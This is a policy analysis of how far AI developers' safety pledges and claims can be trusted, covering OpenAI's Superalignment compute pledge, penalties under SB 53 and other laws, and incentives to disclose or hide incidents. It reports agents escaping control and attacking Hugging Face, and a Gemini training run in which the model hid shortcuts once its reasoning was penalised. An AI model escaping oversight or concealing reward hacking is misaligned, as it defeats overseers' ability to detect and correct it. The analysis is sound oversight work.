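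Anthropic made the largest commitment in October 2026, when it pledged 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Another 2% is possible each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Nolan put Anthropic's market value at close to $1 trillion in late November, which would make the initial 5% worth about $50 billion. The fund may spend the money on any public benefit, not only safety. It could, for example, help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the size of its sacrifice depends on how much the fund eventually gives away.

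Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out how the company defines success, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". For an observer judging trustworthiness, that means asking what any spending figure includes, who checked it, and what the company would otherwise have done with the money.

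### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This looked like spending that a careless developer would be reluctant to make.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute never came close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. Its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech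 Brew in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about some details, such as whether the shortage began before the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. In the summer of 2024 it told US senators that it was upholding the commitment, which Altman described as 20% for safety efforts across the whole company. The original announcement introduced the team and the compute together, so most people understood the promise as being to the Superalignment team. Under the broader reading, the team's small share does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what else the company counted as safety.

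The pledge's wording also allowed other disputes. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that had received 1% to 2% after ten months would still have been on schedule when OpenAI closed it.

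This episode is poor evidence that safety spending is uninformative, because most of the pledged spending seems never to have reached the team. In 2023, observers saw a claim about future spending, which cost almost nothing to make. Anyone who treated the pledge as a budget gave OpenAI credit for a sacrifice it had not yet made. OpenAI's refusals to give the team chips revealed more about its priorities, but outsiders did not know about them until people began to talk.

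Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never enforced this clause and was changing its paperwork. But even an unenforced threat can keep witnesses quiet, which makes breaking a promise harder to detect and therefore less risky. The pledge would have been much stronger evidence if OpenAI had named the team, fixed an amount for each year and let an outsider check the accounts.

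## Penalties for false claims about AI safety

How much observers should believe an easily made claim, such as OpenAI's pledge, depends on what the developer would lose if it were false. Since 2024, several governments have attached penalties to false statements about AI safety. The American penalties written specifically for such statements are far too small to deter a lie of any commercial importance. Older consumer-protection and securities laws can cost a developer much more, though legislators did not write them with AI in mind. All of these laws depend on someone discovering that the statement was false.

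### Who is liable, and for which statements

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statement:

- A *frontier developer*, meaning one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
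- A *large* frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its *frontier AI framework*, a document it has to publish on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting criminally without human oversight or escaping control. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers' mental health.

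The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by lying about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act bans the same two kinds of statement, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to another firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so as of December 2026 it does not yet penalise anyone.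 Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 ties fines to a company's size. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. The grounds include intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. National authorities have a similar power under Article 99, with a limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. These clauses apply to information given to regulators, so they do not cover a false statement in a company's blog post.

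Consumer-protection law covers statements to the public on any subject. The US Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but states can. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and Florida's equivalent allows up to $10,000.

Securities law lets people who buy shares in a public offering recover their losses if the company's registration statement misstated something important, even if the mistake was honest. Investors who sue over later statements have to prove intent or recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also make a company give up what it gained from a fraud and pay a penalty as large as that gain. These rules matter more for AI safety now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

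### What the sums deter

A penalty deters a lie only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds what the liar gains. The table applies this condition to a developer whose turnover was $60 billion in the previous year, assuming a 10% chance of detection and that the liar keeps the gain.

| Law | Statements covered | Maximum penalty | Lies it deters at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; compliance with the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Worth under $100,000 |
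| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | Worth under $100,000, then $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | Information the Commission requests | 3% of turnover: $1.8 billion | Worth under $180 million |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Misleading business practices | $2,500 per violation | Worth under $250 per violation |
| US securities law, private suits | Misstatements important to investors | Investors' losses | Worth under a tenth of those losses |

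A company with Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a false safety claim raised its revenue by 1% for one quarter, it would bring in $168 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter that claim even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection were 10%, a court would have to find 1,680 separate violations for the expected penalty to equal the added revenue.

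SB 53 does not define how to count violations. A misleading sentence that appears in a safety framework, a model's release documents and a letter to the state could count once or three times, but it is hard to see how a court could count 1,680 violations. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The earlier maximum would have made little difference, because a $10 million penalty with a 10% chance of detection deters only lies worth less than $1 million.

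The European fine would be barely large enough to deter the $168 million lie. But the maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, and leading developers grow fast. If the same company's turnover had been $15 billion the year before, the maximum would be $450 million, enough to deter only lies worth under $45 million. The maximum also doesn't depend on the size of the lie, so a regulator has to judge how much of the maximum each lie deserves.

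Damages based on investors' losses grow with the size of the lie, but they are too small to deter it when detection is unlikely. Suppose a false claim lets a company sell its new shares for $1 billion more than they are worth. When the truth comes out, the buyers lose $1 billion, and repaying them only returns the company's gain. If the chance of detection is 10%, the company expects to repay $100 million, which leaves an expected profit of $900 million. Adding an SEC penalty equal to the gain would deter the lie only if the chance of detection were above one half.

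Once a company's shares are trading, it can owe investors far more than it gained from a lie, because they buy the shares from one another. Suppose the lie worth $168 million in revenue also raises the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, or $10 billion. If a fifth of the shares change hands at the inflated price before the truth emerges, the buyers lose $2 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of having to repay that, the company faces an expected cost of $200 million, which is enough to deter the lie. But such suits usually settle for a small fraction of investors' estimated losses. If the settlement is a tenth of the losses, the expected cost falls to $20 million.

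So whether a developer now loses more than it gains from a false safety claim depends heavily on who hears it. A developer might not benefit from lying to investors or to the European Commission. It probably would benefit from lying to the Californian public about catastrophic risk if it faced only the penalties in SB 53, but it would also risk its reputation and a suit under other laws.

### Enforcement so far

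Regulators have the most experience with "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI or how well its AI works. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. In September 2024 the Attorney General of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. The company paid no fine but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks.

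These cases are a poor guide to what a leading developer would face. The companies were small, and investigators could determine whether the claims were true by looking at the software or the test data. No comparable test can establish that a model will not try to escape control.

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The framework required special safeguards for such models, and the group said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed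 GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The accusation does not appear to have led to a penalty.

A much larger case began in July 2026, when experimental models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. No court has ruled on these allegations. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it.

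The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws offer the state more than SB 53 does. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The total penalty can be large because courts can count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

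Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a notice from a privacy group, summarises the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some to plan killings. The suit is about harm to users, not catastrophic risk, but it names Altman personally (PPC Land, 2026), and other cases might also name executives. An executive usually receives only a small part of what a company gains from a lie, so a penalty far too small to deter the company may be enough to deter the person who would have to tell it.

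### Who would find out

The 10% in these calculations is a guess. If the Californian allegations are true, the public learned by accident that OpenAI's assurances were wrong, when its models broke into somebody else's computers. Another developer with equally weak controls could have made the same assurances, and if its models happened not to break into anything, nobody outside the company would know the assurances were wrong.

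*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report urges the state to strengthen its capacity for assessment and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

State officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the law did not require a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury or amounts to a catastrophe. Amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the committee analysis. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to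 strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Outside reviewers can test a claim before anything goes wrong, and their review can correct it without any penalty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report's argument that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In its notice of the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

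METR's second review, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

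A ban on false statements does little to deter such a report, because if the risk was low, the main claim was true, however weak the argument for it. SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, where possible, and keep the original for five years. The withheld examples therefore don't imply that Anthropic broke the law, but they do show that the public version would have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring.

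METR had far better access for its review than an ordinary regulator or investor would have, but it was still not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. If a false claim of low risk could have passed this review, the chance of detecting one without such a review must be even lower.

Inviting reviewers can nevertheless be a signal in itself. An honest developer gives up some staff time and suffers some embarrassment, while a dishonest one risks exposure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions. Without some assurance of this kind, readers could not tell whether a favourable result had been edited. Because taking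 part was voluntary, a developer with something serious to hide could still have refused.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees can detect lies that no reviewer would find, because they know which tests the company skipped. If they raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, this would deter lying as much as a penalty five times as large. It would also burden honest developers less than the larger penalty would, if employees rarely make false accusations.

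Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law or poses a catastrophic danger, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The agreements that once threatened OpenAI's departing staff with the loss of their shares would now be unlawful if they stopped covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

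But SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The committee analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. An engineer who comes across a falsified test result while working on something else may not qualify either. SB 53 leaves in place an older section of California's labour code under which other employees can also report violations, so "illusion" is too strong.

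The larger weakness is that whistleblowers have little to gain. They risk their careers, and everyone else shares the benefit. A sparrow that attacks a cheat faces the same free-rider problem. The SEC tries to solve this problem for whistleblowers by paying them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even a reward of 30% of its maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for a researcher at a leading developer.

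### Vague claims and withdrawn ones

A developer can avoid making a false claim by making a vague one. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex relied on an ambiguity in a document OpenAI had written. SB 53 may encourage such ambiguity, because it also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. For example, a company that promises to test its models every week and misses one week in twenty has broken its framework. A rival that promises "appropriate testing" and tests once a month probably hasn't, even though it tests about a quarter as often.

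SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors, but lets the developer decide what to say about each. *Trust but Verify* identifies the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make. A regulator could remove much of the advantage of being vague by requiring every developer to state which models it tests and how often.

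If precise claims are easy for honest developers to make and risky for others, customers and investors should take a vague claim as a bad sign. This inference works only once precise claims are common. While every developer writes vaguely, an observer learns nothing from another vague document, as in any pooling equilibrium.

A company can still drop a precise commitment. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision when it organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed the statement.

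Laws against false statements do not stop a company from withdrawing a safety commitment. A promise is not false when made if the company means to keep it, and nobody has shown that Anthropic did not mean to keep its promise. SB 53 expressly allows a large developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. One argument for allowing such changes is that a company that cannot revise its commitments may lose ground to less careful rivals. Forbidding withdrawal would also discourage companies from making commitments at all.

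Anthropic's reputation suffered, but after the company had enjoyed more than two years of whatever trust the pledge had earned. An observer should therefore ask how much a company would lose by withdrawing a commitment. A company that promised a year's notice before weakening its policy, or put up money that it would forfeit by doing so, would be easier to believe than one that could change its policy overnight.

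### Honest mistakes and claims that nobody can check

Developers do not fully understand their own models, so some of their false statements will be honest mistakes. Punishing these mistakes raises the cost of honesty. Suppose a liar has a 10% chance of being punished and an honest developer has a 4% chance. Lying then adds only 6 percentage points to the risk of punishment, so the penalty would have to exceed $2.8 billion to deter a lie worth $168 million. Honest developers would each lose at least $112 million on average, and a careful company might reasonably decide to publish nothing.

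SB 53 deals with this by exempting a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If good faith were enough, a developer could protect itself by not running tests that might reveal a danger. It could then believe sincerely, but unreasonably, that its models were safe. The exemption also makes liars less likely to be punished, because it is hard to prove what a company believed. It is probably still worth having, because the same claim about a new model can be a lie from one developer and a fair guess from another.

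False claims are harder to deter when nobody can yet verify them. No existing test can establish, for example, that a model has no hidden goals. If only one lie in a thousand were detected, deterring the $168 million lie would take a penalty of $168 billion, more than most companies could pay. US courts also treat statements of opinion leniently. A company that writes "we believe the risk is low" is liable mainly if it doesn't believe this or leaves out facts that undermine the basis for its opinion.

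One answer is to penalise missing evidence instead of falsehood. The Federal Trade Commission already requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Under a similar rule for AI, an investigator with access to a developer's records could check which tests it had run when it made a claim and whether they supported it, without having to establish whether the model is safe, which nobody may know. METR's reviews covered much the same question. A developer could still satisfy such a rule with poor tests if nobody had better ones, so a claim that passed would deserve only as much trust as the tests behind it.

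### When a penalty falls on candour

A penalty can also reduce honesty if it falls on people who admit to something and misses those who keep quiet. Google described an example from AI training in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see how they reached a result. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

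Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the penalty was more likely to fall on an open shortcut than a concealed one, so the difference between the two chances in the enforcement condition was negative, and a larger penalty would only have strengthened the reason to conceal. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

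A company is not a model in training, but it can face the same incentive. Suppose a developer loses control of a model during a test and nobody outside notices. If it reports the incident, it suffers bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. If it hides the incident, it pays a penalty only if someone finds out. It will report only if

cost of admitting < chance of detection × penalty for hiding

SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is also $1 million. With a 10% chance of detection, a developer gains by hiding any incident that would cost it more than $100,000 to admit.

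Regulators can change either side of this inequality, by making the consequences of admitting an incident milder or the penalties for concealing it heavier. SB 53 does the first by exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law, but it grants no immunity for what they reveal. The US aviation regulator goes further and usually waives the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA. An AI regulator could do the same for accidents while keeping heavy penalties for concealment.

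California's suit against OpenAI could encourage other developers to disclose incidents or to hide them, depending on what the court penalises. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to the state's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. In the complaint, the Attorney General cites the larger number as evidence of danger and also accuses OpenAI of withholding details. If the court penalises OpenAI mainly for the incidents, other developers will have a reason to keep worse records and admit less. They will have a reason to disclose their own incidents if the penalty is mainly for what OpenAI concealed or misrepresented.
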